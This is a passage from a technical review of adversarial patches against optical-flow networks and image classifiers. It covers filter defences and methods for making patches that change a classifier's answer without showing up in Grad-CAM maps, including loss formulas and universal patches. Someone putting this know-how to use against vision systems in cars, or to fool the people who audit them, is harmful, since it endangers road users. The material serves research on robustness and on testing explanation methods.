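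| PWC-Net | 13.26 | 14.61 | 14.52 |
| RAFT | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.36 |
| GMA | 0.61 | 1.55 | 1.39 |
| FlowFormer | 0.62 | 1.42 | 1.30 |

Both filters make every network less accurate. LGS adds between 0.79 and 2.03 pixels of error, a small increase for SpyNet but enough to more than double RAFT's error. The errors of RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer are so low that these versions were probably trained on the KITTI frames used to test them. In the tests by Schrodi and colleagues, RAFT's error was 5.86 pixels. The relative loss of accuracy might be smaller on unfamiliar footage.

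The next table shows the effect of patches as the average distance in pixels between the network's flow on attacked frames and on clean frames. The same defence is applied to both, and the patch area is left out of the average. The standard patch was optimised without any defence.

| Network | No defence, standard patch | LGS, standard patch | LGS, LGS-aware patch | ILP, standard patch | ILP, ILP-aware patch |
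|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 73.74 | 3.75 | 23.36 | 4.66 | 55.26 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 1.78 | 2.97 | 3.27 | 3.11 | 3.25 |
| SpyNet | 1.48 | 3.97 | 4.05 | 3.34 | 3.36 |
| PWC-Net | 2.17 | 3.34 | 4.13 | 3.29 | 4.25 |
| RAFT | 0.33 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.49 |
| GMA | 0.56 | 1.31 | 1.60 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| FlowFormer | 0.57 | 1.30 | 1.67 | 1.41 | 1.81 |

On FlowNetC, LGS blocks about 95% of the standard patch's effect. A patch designed to get past LGS changes the flow by about a third as much as a patch does without a defence. ILP provides much less protection against an attacker who knows about it.

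The attacker does not need to know exactly which filter is in use. On FlowNetC, a patch optimised against LGS changed the flow by 23.04 pixels when the defence was ILP, and a patch optimised against ILP changed it by 10.99 pixels when the defence was LGS. Scheurer and colleagues advise against using FlowNetC even with a defence. The flow of Robust FlowNetC changes less without a filter than FlowNetC's does with one.

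For the other six networks, the filters multiply the effect of the standard patch by between 1.5 and 4.4. These patches were made without any knowledge of the filters, so the increase can't be due to the attacker getting around them. For RAFT with LGS, a defence-aware patch adds only 0.01 pixels to the change.

### The checkerboard test

The most effective defence-aware patches for RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer contained fine noise, which the filters detect easily, even though the penalty should have made the patches smooth.

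Scheurer and colleagues found an explanation by comparing the flow fields. On a clean frame, LGS blackened details all over the scene, and RAFT's flow for a car was badly wrong. When the frame contained the noisy patch, the flow for the same car was much better, because the filter acted on the patch and left more of the scene intact.

This can happen because of the rescaling step. Suppose gradients in a clean frame range from 0 to 100, and a block on the car averages 20. The block's rescaled average is 0.2, so LGS flags it. Adding a patch with gradients of up to 200 lowers that rescaled average to 0.1, and LGS no longer flags the block, even though the car has not changed.

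To test the explanation, the researchers used their checkerboard patch, whose sharp edges trigger both filters without optimisation. It changed RAFT's flow by 0.19 pixels with no defence, 1.45 with LGS and 1.53 with ILP. For RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer, the checkerboard changed the defended flow by an amount within 0.06 pixels of the change caused by the optimised defence-aware patches.

The error against the true flow shows that most of this change was an improvement. The table gives RAFT's EPE. Its last row uses the standard patch where there is no defence, and otherwise the patch optimised against that column's defence.

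| Frames | No defence | LGS | ILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.36 |
| With checkerboard | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| With optimised patch | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.68 |

With ILP, RAFT's error is half as large on attacked frames as on clean ones. GMA, FlowFormer and Robust FlowNetC also have lower error on attacked frames, although the improvement is smaller for Robust FlowNetC. FlowNetC is different because an optimised patch damages its flow far more than the filter damages it on clean frames. Even so, with LGS, the checkerboard changed FlowNetC's flow by 3.69 pixels, almost as much as the standard patch did (3.75). LGS may therefore remove nearly all of the standard patch's effect, and most of the remaining change may come from detail that the filter now leaves intact.

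### What the robustness score counts

The robustness score is the distance from the flow estimated on the clean frame, so it counts improvements as well as damage. Suppose the true flow at a pixel is (10, 0). The filter damages the clean frame, so the network estimates (8, 0). When the frame contains a checkerboard, the filter leaves the area around the pixel unchanged, and the network estimates (10, 0). This change of 2 pixels counts as a weakness, although the attack has made the estimate correct.

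The score is informative if the clean flow is a reasonable baseline, but a defence that damages clean frames makes that baseline worse. The finding that LGS and ILP "harm the robustness" of six networks is therefore correct in the narrow sense that the defended networks give less stable output. Their output under attack is not necessarily less accurate.

RAFT's error against the true flow is 0.68 pixels with ILP and an optimised patch, compared with 0.80 pixels with no defence and the standard patch. This is not good evidence that ILP helps RAFT under attack, because Scheurer and colleagues selected the patches that changed the flow most, so a patch that improved the flow could count as a strong attack. An attacker who wants the flow to be wrong would instead choose patches by their error against the true flow, and might find one that does more damage to the defended network.

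A stronger reason not to filter RAFT's input is that the filter more than doubles the error on clean KITTI frames. In a car, it would run on every frame, although the car would rarely encounter an adversarial patch.

### Settings and data

Scheurer and colleagues chose the filter settings by testing FlowNetC with the standard patch, seeking a balance between stopping the patch and leaving clean flow unchanged. They then used the same settings for all seven networks. RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer have much less to gain from a strong filter, so gentler settings might suit them better. The tests do not show how well a filter tuned to each network would perform.

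The results also depend on the footage. On HD1K, a set of real driving scenes, and on Spring, the filters reduced accuracy and robustness for every network except FlowNetC, which became more robust. On Spring, RAFT's error on unattacked frames rose from 0.29 to 0.66 pixels with LGS and to 0.40 with ILP.

On Sintel, by contrast, the filters did little harm on unattacked frames, and some networks became more robust. With LGS, RAFT's error on unattacked frames rose only from 0.84 to 0.86 pixels on Sintel's "clean" rendering. On the "final" rendering, the standard patch moved GMA's flow by 4.72 pixels without a defence and by 0.34 pixels with LGS. Very large gradients are distributed differently in Sintel than in KITTI, HD1K and Spring, which probably explains why the filters behave differently. However, Sintel is an older animated film, and the filters did worst on the footage most like a car's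 recordings.

Scheurer and colleagues argue that adding a filter effectively creates a new network, so anyone proposing such a defence should report accuracy on clean frames again. They also recommend attacking the complete system with a strong method adapted to the defence, because testing with patches made for the undefended network shows little about its robustness. If flow is only one component of a larger system, such as one for action recognition, they recommend testing the flow separately, because the system may rely so little on flow that its final label stays correct even when the defence does nothing to protect the flow.

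The study covers only defences that search for large image gradients. It predicts the same weakness in similar filters, but leaves open whether more specialised methods could protect flow.

### Detection inside the network and newer repair methods

Some detectors for classifiers use an attribution map rather than the pixels to find patches. For flow networks, *Spatially Constrained Adversarial Attack Detection and Localization in the Representation Space* (2023) proposes SADL, which examines the network's inner activations. It needs clean frames for comparison but no training and no examples of attacks.

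SADL runs the network on clean frame pairs and records the activation of every unit in one layer. For a new pair, it gives each unit a p-value, which is the share of its clean activations that were larger than the new one. If 6 of 200 clean activations were larger, the p-value is 0.03. On an ordinary frame pair, about 5% of units should have a p-value below 0.05. If 40 of 100 units in one small area do, the area is suspicious.

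The method searches for the group of units whose p-values deviate most from those expected by chance. It considers only groups within a compact area, because a search over all groups could find a suspicious-looking one in the random noise of any clean frame. With RAFT as the network and patches covering 4.8% of the image, SADL reached an average precision of 0.946 on KITTI and 0.951 on Sintel, where 1 is perfect.

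SADL leaves the frames unchanged, so it cannot make the flow on clean frames worse. It also doesn't repair the flow, so something else has to decide what to do after a warning. A harmless sticker on the windscreen might also produce unusual activations, since it hides part of the scene and stays still while everything around it moves. An attacker who knows about SADL could add a penalty for unusual activations to the loss, much as Scheurer and colleagues added one for sharp changes in colour.

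Lao and colleagues proposed an averaging defence in 2025, but their flow experiments tested it against an attack that added a size-limited perturbation to the first frame only. The results therefore do not show whether averaging would stop a patch that appears in both frames.

Better image repair could make detect-and-remove defences less harmful to clean frames. *DiffPAD* (2024) combines patch detection with a diffusion model, an image generator that can restore damaged pictures. The paper also describes detectors that do not rely on image gradients, including a network trained to outline patches pixel by pixel and a method that finds areas with unusually high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values are. A realistic repair might not be enough for flow, because if the generator fills the same gap with slightly different texture in each frame, the flow network could estimate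 motion that isn't there.

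## Patches that change a classification and stay out of the Grad-CAM map

The filters in the flow experiments searched for patches in the pixels of a frame. With an image classifier, an investigator can also compute an attribution map for the wrong answer. If the patch is an ordinary one, the map usually highlights it. In an example from *Vax-a-Net* (2020), a paper on training classifiers to resist patches, a patch made a network label a great white shark "wallaby", and the Grad-CAM map for "wallaby" was strongest on the patch.

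*Towards Hiding Adversarial Examples from Network Interpretation*, an earlier workshop version of the paper by Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, describes a hypothetical pedestrian whose T-shirt carries a patch that makes a self-driving car crash. An investigator who ran Grad-CAM on the car's images could identify the wearer. The researchers therefore designed a patch that changes the network's classification without being highlighted in the Grad-CAM map. In the full paper, they also proposed using such patches to test how accurate explanation methods are.

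### Adding the map to the loss

An ordinary targeted patch minimises $-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability the classifier gives to the target class $t$. This is zero when the classifier is certain of the target and grows as $p_t$ falls. To hide the patch, Subramanya and colleagues divide the Grad-CAM map for the target class by its total, so that the values of the resulting map $\hat G^t$ add up to 1. They then add up the values inside the patch area and include the sum as a penalty:

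$$\hat z = \arg\min_z\ \Big[-\log p_t(\tilde x) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\,\hat G^t_{ij}(\tilde x)\Big].$$

As before, $z$ is the patch, $\tilde x$ is the image with the patch pasted in, and the mask $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

The sum in the penalty is the energy ratio, the share of the map's total value that falls inside the patch area. Subramanya and colleagues also use it to measure how well a finished patch is hidden. Their patches are 64 × 64 pixels in 224 × 224 images, or 8.2% of the image, so a uniform map would have an energy ratio of 8.2%. In VGG, such a patch covers 4 × 4 of the map's 14 × 14 cells. If those 16 cells add up to 30 and the whole map adds up to 400, the energy ratio is 7.5%.

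The optimisation starts from random pixels. Each round moves every colour value by a fixed step in the direction that lowers the loss. The main experiment used 750 rounds per image and $\lambda = 0.05$. The attacker needs the network's weights and, in this version, makes a new patch for every image.

A weight of 0.05 looks too small to matter, but three hypothetical patches show how it works:

| Patch | Target probability | Energy ratio | Loss |
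|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 76% | 0.010 + 0.038 = 0.048 |
| B | 0.97 | 7% | 0.030 + 0.004 = 0.034 |
| C | 0.40 | 0% | 0.916 + 0 = 0.916 |

Patch B has a lower loss than A because it nearly disappears from the map while the classifier's confidence in the target is only slightly lower. Patch C is far worse than either. The penalty cannot exceed 0.05, so it matters mainly when the classifier is already confident of the target and the first term is close to zero.

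In the untargeted version, any wrong answer will do. If $p_c$ is the probability of the original answer and $a$ is whichever class currently ranks first, the loss is

$$\max(0,\ M + \log p_c) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\,\hat G^a_{ij}, \qquad M = -\log 0.001 \approx 6.9.$$

The first term reaches zero once $p_c$ falls below 0.001, the chance level for 1,000 classes. Without this floor, the program could keep lowering the loss by pushing $p_c$ from 0.001 to 0.0001 or lower, and would do little to optimize the map.

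### Why a faithful map should mark the patch

Subramanya and colleagues argue that Grad-CAM must be wrong if it does not highlight a successful patch, since only the patch's pixels changed. They also chose the target class at random from the 999 incorrect classes, so the rest of the photograph probably contains little evidence for it.

The random draw matters because an untargeted patch can change a label to that of a similar-looking class. In one of the untargeted examples, an ordinary patch changed the label of a black grouse to "partridge". The two birds look alike, so a map for "partridge" that highlights the bird could well be correct. The same reasoning does not apply to a French bulldog and a soccer ball, which do not look alike.

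In a simple additive model, the score for "soccer ball" is the sum of a contribution from the patch and one from the rest of the image. Suppose the score on the attacked image is 15. If the map correctly attributes 6.8% of the score to the patch, the patch contributed about 1 and the rest of the image about 14. But the rest of the image is unchanged, so the clean photograph would already have had a "soccer ball" score of about 14, which is very unlikely for a class drawn at random.

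A real network is not additive, because the patch can interact with the background. So the argument rules out a map with almost no heat on the patch only if these interactions do not dominate.

Another possible objection is that a patch could change the label by lowering the score for "French bulldog" instead of raising the one for "soccer ball", in which case a Grad-CAM map for "soccer ball" would correctly leave the patch out. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) criticises Grad-CAM for explaining one class score at a time, when the label depends on how the scores compare. This is unlikely to explain the results for random targets, because a randomly drawn class usually starts with a lower score than many others, and lowering just one of those scores would not make it the highest.

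Attacks that alter the whole image do not support a comparable argument, because they may strengthen real evidence anywhere in the image. These attacks include the faint perturbations that Ghorbani and colleagues had already used to change the map without changing the label.

Subramanya and colleagues tried a whole-image version of their attack on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each colour value by at most 8/255. They computed Grad-CAM for the original class and drew a box around the highlighted area. The box failed to match the object's true position on 66.68% of clean images, 67.74% after an ordinary attack and 76.02% after theirs. The overlap with the clean image's map, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.77 after the ordinary attack and 0.64 after theirs.

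These changes are hard to interpret because the attack lowers the probability of the original class, so a faithful map for that class might well show less heat on the object. The researchers acknowledge that this experiment does not necessarily show that Grad-CAM is wrong.

### Results for targeted patches

The main test used VGG19-BN, a 19-layer version of VGG with batch normalisation, and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The researchers put the patch in the top left corner, where it would not cover the main object. They tested two other classifiers, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, on 5,000 of the images with the patch in the top right corner. The last row of the table is for GAIN, a network trained on object outlines as well as labels so that its Grad-CAM maps would cover the objects more accurately.

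| Network | Ordinary patch: target success | Ordinary patch: energy ratio | Hidden patch: target success | Hidden patch: energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19-BN | 99.98% | 76.26% | 77.88% | 6.80% |
| ResNet-34 | 100.0% | 61.9% | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.6% | 5.3% |
| GAIN | 94.34% | 37.90% | 94.70% | 3.2% |

On all four networks, the hidden patch gets no more Grad-CAM heat than an average area of the same size. On VGG19-BN, hiding the patch lowers the target success rate by about 22 percentage points. Most of the failures are still misclassifications, since the network gave a third label on about 19% of the images and kept its original label on only 2.95%.

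The failures could affect the average energy ratio, because a map for "soccer ball" explains little if the network did not predict "soccer ball". If the 6.80% average covers all images and the failures had no heat on the patch, the average for successful patches would be 6.80% / 0.7788 = 8.7%. That is still far below 76%, so the failures cannot account for the result.

Subramanya and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the attack being harder, but the loss suggests a more specific cause. If the target class does not rank first, its probability is at most 0.5, so the first term of the loss is at least 0.69. An ordinary patch that the classifier confidently assigns to the target class has a total loss of little more than 0.05, even if it takes up the whole Grad-CAM map. Each failure therefore has a higher loss than an ordinary patch would have had, so the optimisation stopped at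 a poor solution. The fixed step size may be the cause. When the classifier is confident, the penalty determines the direction of most steps, and a full-sized step can push the image out of the target class. Better settings might raise the success rate.

Results also vary somewhat between images, which the averages don't show. In one failure in the supplement by Subramanya and colleagues, the patch changed the classification from "radiator grille" to "stole", but Grad-CAM still partly highlighted the patch.

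The workshop paper gives the same success rates for VGG19-BN as the full paper but lower energy ratios. The ratio fell from 58.39% to 5.21% for targeted patches and from 38.95% to 2.00% for untargeted ones. The full paper's figures for untargeted patches are 50.87% and 2.61%. All four ratios in the full paper are about 1.31 times those in the workshop paper, so the researchers probably changed how they normalised the map rather than the attack. The absolute levels are therefore somewhat uncertain, but the ratio for targeted patches falls by about 91% in both versions.

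A patch can be hidden from GAIN's Grad-CAM map without reducing its target success, even though GAIN's training directly supervised those maps. That training taught GAIN to produce good maps for photographs of ordinary objects and did not cover optimised patches. The ordinary patch has a lower energy ratio on GAIN than on the other networks. Comparisons with those networks are loose, because GAIN used a different dataset, PASCAL VOC 2012, with only 20 classes. A VOC image can show several labelled objects, so the researchers used the class with the lowest predicted probability as the target.

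Untargeted patches are easier to hide because the program can use any wrong class that combines well with a patch whose values in the Grad-CAM map are low. Only 0.05% of the images kept their original label, about the same as with an ordinary patch (0.06%), and the energy ratio was 2.61%. For the black grouse, the hidden patch led to "baseball" instead of "partridge".

### Removing the cold spot

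An energy ratio of 2.61% is less than a third of the patch's share of the image. An investigator who knew about the attack could therefore look for an unusually cold area of the map. Subramanya and colleagues responded with a patch meant to produce a more even map. They kept it in the top left corner but rewarded heat in the top right corner instead of penalising heat on the patch. This took 1,000 rounds and a much larger weight, $\lambda = 0.75$.

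| Patch | Target success | Energy ratio, top left (patch) | Energy ratio, top right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 76.96% | 1.65% |
| Uniform-map | 83.5% | 14.99% | 7.57% |

The top right corner ends up with close to 8.2% of the heat, the share it would have in a uniform map. The patch area has nearly twice that share, but this doesn't look suspicious in a map that also has warm areas elsewhere. In the published examples, the patch doesn't stand out as either hot or cold. The experiment didn't include human viewers, so it doesn't show how often a person would notice the patch.

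### One hidden patch for many images

To be useful on a T-shirt, a patch has to work in more than one image. Subramanya and colleagues made universal patches by summing the loss over all the training images, so that one patch had to change the classification and stay out of the Grad-CAM map on each of them. They made one patch for each of the 20 VOC classes on GAIN, with $\lambda = 0.09$, and tested the patches on new images.

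| Target class | Ordinary: success (%) | Ordinary: energy (%) | Hidden: success (%) | Hidden: energy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 99.4 | 86.3 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| Bicycle | 97.0 | 64.8 | 97.4 | 0.8 |
| Bird | 100 | 90.3 | 99.3 | 0.6 |
| Boat | 98.8 | 47.7 | 84.5 | 0.3 |
| Bottle | 100 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| Bus | 92.6 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.2 |
| Car | 93.2 | 78.3 | 99.7 | 1.4 |
| Cat | 99.8 | 48.4 | 99.6 | 0.6 |
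| Chair | 99.3 | 84.5 | 98.7 | 0.6 |
| Cow | 100 | 94.4 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Dining table | 99.0 | 78.2 | 87.3 | 3.7 |
| Dog | 100 | 90.9 | 94.7 | 0.0 |
| Horse | 99.9 | 16.9 | 98.3 | 0.0 |
| Motorbike | 99.2 | 85.0 | 99.4 | 1.2 |
| Person | 99.8 | 78.6 | 99.8 | 0.8 |
| Potted plant | 98.7 | 1.1 | 99.2 | 0.0 |
| Sheep | 99.8 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 2.7 |
| Sofa | 99.6 | 85.4 | 93.8 | 2.6 |
| Train | 99.5 | 83.0 | 99.2 | 0.1 |
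| TV monitor | 100 | 98.2 | 99.0 | 0.0 |

The hidden patches succeed on 93.6% of images on average, compared with 98.8% for the ordinary ones, and their average energy ratio is 0.9%. The exception is the patch for "cow", which succeeds on only 34.3%. Since the table reports one hidden patch per class, it cannot show whether "cow" is a hard target or the optimisation run for that patch went badly.

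The ordinary patches for "bus" and "potted plant" are more revealing because they were optimised only to change the label, not to avoid the map. Both nearly always change it, yet their energy ratios are 0.0% and 1.1%. Subramanya and colleagues mention the "bus" case in a figure caption but do not pursue it. These results mean that Grad-CAM can miss the cause of an answer even when the input wasn't designed to evade it, because of how the method averages gradients. They also make the test a little less one-sided, since a sceptic could dismiss the hidden patch as an artificial input made to exploit one formula, but that objection doesn't apply to the ordinary patches.

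Even the experiments with universal patches don't demonstrate the T-shirt scenario. The program pasted the patches digitally into photographs, and the experiments include no printed patches, camera footage or networks whose weights the attacker doesn't have. The hidden-patch loss also doesn't include the random positions, rotations and scales that Brown and colleagues used, although an attacker could add them.

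### Checking the patch with occlusion

A patch that exploits Grad-CAM's formula might still show up in maps made by a method that works differently. Subramanya and colleagues tested this on GAIN with occlusion maps, which they made by covering one small area at a time with a black square. The energy ratio in these maps was 80.44% for the ordinary patch and 31.59% for the patch optimised against Grad-CAM.

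In the occlusion map, the patch has an energy ratio of 31.59%, nearly four times what a uniform map would give, so its area is still much hotter than average. The researchers' description of the patch as hidden in both kinds of map is therefore too strong for occlusion. An investigator using occlusion would have good reason to look at the patch, though less than with an ordinary patch.

In an occlusion map, heat in the background means that covering the background lowered the target score. About 68% of the heat is outside the patch for the hidden patch, compared with about 20% for the ordinary one. Part of this may be a side effect of the black square, which is itself an unusual input. But the hidden patch may also rely more on the background, in which case the greater weight Grad-CAM places there would be partly correct.

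This interpretation doesn't fully justify Grad-CAM's map. On the same network, Grad-CAM assigns the hidden patch 3.2% of the heat, about a tenth of what occlusion assigns it. Even if occlusion's figure is exactly right and much of the effect depends on the background, Grad-CAM greatly understates the patch's influence.

The size of the square also matters. A small square covers only part of the patch, and the rest may be enough to keep the target score high. A square as large as the patch would cover all of it and leave only unaltered pixels visible, so the target score should normally drop sharply. This would be hard to avoid for an attacker who controls only the pixels in the patch.

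### The sanity checks that Grad-CAM had passed

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) suspected that some maps look convincing only because they trace the outlines of objects, so they devised two tests for explanation methods. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, does not use the network, but its output can look very similar to an attribution map.

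The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working down to the input, and computes a new map at each stage. Inception v3 took 17 stages. By the end, no learned weights remain, so a map that depends on them should look completely different. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images. If its maps look the same as those of a normally trained network, the explanation method does not reflect the relationship between images and labels.

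Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed when the network's weights were random. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

With several groups of layers randomised, methods that multiply the gradient by the input still produced maps showing the outline of a bird, although the ranking of positive and negative values was unrelated to the original one. The outline remained because of the multiplication. In an image of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel is 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the gradient is, and the digit stays visible even if the gradient is pure noise.

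Grad-CAM's result depended somewhat on which of several measures Adebayo and colleagues used to compare maps. By structural similarity, an index of how alike two pictures look, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid, which makes all its maps smooth.

The checks are good at exposing methods that ignore the network, but passing them does not show that a map highlights the right place. A method that used the weights to calculate an arbitrary position for a hot spot would pass both tests, because random weights would move the spot, but its maps would be useless. The checks also do not include images altered to mislead, so Grad-CAM's pass in 2018 does not conflict with its failure on hidden patches. Adebayo and colleagues offered the checks as a step towards stricter evaluation, "rather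 than a verdict on existing methods".

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later questioned even the failures on the weight test, reporting that the outcome depends on the data and the task. It used images constructed to contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation passed the test as well as ordinary gradients did, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

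Researchers still use these checks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies the weight test to a new kind of classifier and takes the low similarity between maps as evidence that the maps show what the network relies on. Low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights, which is not enough to justify this conclusion.

A stricter test requires knowing in advance which pixels matter. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) sets some of a network's weights to zero so that the network cannot use part of the image, and shows that Grad-CAM can highlight that part anyway. This is the opposite of the hidden patch, which changes the classification without appearing in the map. The paper also notes that Grad-CAM passes the sanity checks.

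### Later tests with a known cause

Subramanya and colleagues hoped that others would use their attack to evaluate explanation methods, and their public code makes both kinds of patch for any photograph a user supplies. Later, larger tests also used a known cause but introduced it differently.

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, trained networks with backdoors. Some of the training images carried a stamp, such as a coloured square, and a false label. The networks learnt to give that label to any image with the stamp and to classify other images normally. The stamp, or trigger, is therefore a known cause of the false label, and nobody has to optimise it for each image. In one example, a yellow square made a network classify an image as "tench", a kind of fish, but the map highlighted some hay.

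Lin and colleagues tested seven explanation methods on 36 such networks. For each map, they drew a box around the area it highlighted most strongly and measured the box's overlap with the trigger as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. They also replaced the pixels inside the box with those of the original image and measured the share of images for which this restored the correct label, which they call the recovering rate.

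Grad-CAM's results show why both measures are necessary. On VGG16, with a 40-pixel trigger in the corner, the overlap was 0.17 and the correct label returned on only 13% of images. On ResNet-50, with a 20-pixel trigger in the corner, the overlap was 0.16 but the correct label returned on every image. Grad-CAM must have found the ResNet-50 trigger and marked too large an area around it. A box 50 pixels wide around a 20-pixel trigger, for instance, has an overlap of 400 / 2,500 = 0.16. On VGG16, the boxes usually left enough of the trigger uncovered for it to keep working. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image, had a recovering rate of 75% in the same VGG16 test.

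Six of the seven methods failed to mark the whole trigger. Lin and colleagues did not design the triggers to avoid any map, so these failures are more like the case of the ordinary "bus" patch than the cases of the hidden patches.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that Lin and colleagues cannot guarantee that the backdoor trigger alone changed the answer. The hidden patch raises the same doubt when it may be working together with the background. Yang and colleagues' own benchmark, BackX, also uses backdoors. It replaces the pixels that the attribution map marks in the stamped image with clean ones, to test whether the map has found what controls the answer.

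Yang and colleagues judge a benchmark by whether it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, keeps its inputs similar to the training data, has a known correct answer, and uses a measure that responds to errors in the map. They argue that the sanity checks fail the first criterion because a network with random weights computes a different function, so a difference between two maps may come from the function instead of the explanation method.

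The hidden patch does well on the first criterion because the attacker doesn't change the weights. It does less well on the second because an optimised patch looks unlike anything in the training data. The reverse is true of a backdoor trigger, which the network has seen many times in training, but only because someone retrained it for that purpose. Grad-CAM has failed with both kinds of planted cause, which is harder to excuse than failing with only one.

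*Jujutsu* (2021) detects patches using attribution maps and tests its detector against a patch optimized with a similar penalty on the map. *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024) extends the attack to a single perturbation that covers the whole image and works on many photographs. Because this perturbation has no known location, it can be used to show that an attack is hard to notice, but not that a particular map is wrong.

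Grad-CAM is still a common way to illustrate what an attack does. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) uses it to show which regions support the attacker's target class, but notes that the maps do not establish that those regions contribute causally.

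## How Grad-CAM can miss the cause, and what follows for patch detectors

Subramanya and colleagues showed that a patch can change a classifier's answer without being highlighted in the Grad-CAM map, but they did not test how this happens. Grad-CAM's formula and the design of the networks suggest three explanations. Averaging the gradients may cancel the patch's contribution, the patch may act through units far from it, or it may change the answer by lowering the scores of other classes. These are inferences, although later work has analysed the averaging step in detail.

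### Averaging over positions

Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient. Take a channel with only two positions. Its gradients are +3 and −3, and its activations are 2 and 0. If the class score is the sum of each gradient times its activation, it is

$$3 \cdot 2 + (-3) \cdot 0 = 6.$$

The whole score comes from the first position. But the channel's weight is (3 − 3)/2 = 0, so the map is zero at both positions.

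The gradients don't have to cancel exactly. If the second gradient is −5, the score is still 6, but the weight is −1. The map value at the first position is then −2, which Grad-CAM sets to zero.

This can happen in VGG because its last convolutional layer feeds into fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every position in every channel. A feature can therefore count towards "soccer ball" in the top left corner and against it elsewhere. A patch in that corner can activate such features strongly without adding heat to the map. The patch can also change the gradients, because they depend on which units in the fully connected layers are active.

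Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified the averaging step as a flaw and proposed a method without it. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position and then adds up the channels:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}.$$

In the two-position example, this gives 6 and 0, which is correct. If a network has one fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer, the HiResCAM values add up to the class score, apart from a constant. The map then shows exactly how much each position in the convolutional layer contributed to the score. VGG has three fully connected layers, so this guarantee does not cover it.

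Draelos and Carin were mainly concerned with the opposite error, where Grad-CAM highlights places the network did not use. They compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM with the true contributions in two networks trained on PASCAL VOC. HiResCAM's distance from the truth was zero, as the proof guarantees. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and the network. In one of their examples, Grad-CAM did leave out part of the cause, highlighting only the plant for "potted plant" although the network had also used other parts of the photograph.

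They also asked 42 crowd workers to compare the two maps for 250 image-class pairs. For 18 of the 20 classes, the workers more often chose Grad-CAM's map as the one focused on the object. Someone who picks an explanation method by how well its maps fit the objects would therefore often pick the less faithful one. The two exceptions were "bus" and "potted plant", the same classes whose ordinary patches barely appeared in Grad-CAM's maps in the 2019 study. That may be a coincidence, since the two studies used different networks.

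*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* includes a theorem about Grad-CAM's single weight per channel. For a small untrained network that has more than 20 channels and cannot use the lower half of the image, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image has some activity, including in the unused half. This is weaker evidence than the paper's experiment with a trained network, because the theorem's channel weights are random with an average of zero. A map value is therefore as likely to be negative as positive before Grad-CAM removes the negative ones, so a given spot in the unused half would be highlighted in only about half of such networks.

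### Units far from the patch

Enlarging Grad-CAM's coarse grid to image size assumes that each position describes the part of the image beneath it. Draelos and Carin call the enlargement acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships, but a unit's receptive field can be much larger than the area it covers on the enlarged map.

VGG19 has 16 convolutional layers with filters 3 pixels wide, in blocks of 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4. A pooling layer between blocks halves the resolution, so one step equals 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels of the image in the five blocks. Each convolution widens the receptive field by two steps, and each of the four pooling layers before the last block widens it by one. At the last convolution, the receptive field is

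$$1 + 2\,(2 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 2 + 4 \cdot 4 + 4 \cdot 8 + 4 \cdot 16) + (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 252 \text{ pixels}.$$

The image is only 224 pixels wide, so the four positions in the middle of the 14 × 14 grid each depend on the entire image. A 64-pixel patch in the top left corner overlaps the receptive fields of 144 of the 196 positions, although it covers only 16 of them on the map. The patch could therefore create "soccer ball" features in the middle of the grid, and Grad-CAM would then place the heat on the dog.

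A distant pixel normally has little influence on a unit, because far fewer paths through the network connect the unit to the edge of its receptive field than to the centre. But an attacker optimises the patch, and penalising heat inside the patch area favours patches whose effect appears elsewhere.

The trained network in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* shows how far information spreads before it reaches the map. The network is a VGG16 with the connections cut from the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in its last convolutional layer, or 64% of the grid. Only the bottom 24% of the image, a strip 54 pixels high, could no longer affect the answer, because the remaining five rows still responded to everything above it.

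In this case, the Grad-CAM map can correctly identify which positions in the layer mattered but still highlight the wrong part of the image. HiResCAM has the same limitation because its guarantee applies to positions in the last convolutional layer, not to pixels.

### Lowering the other classes

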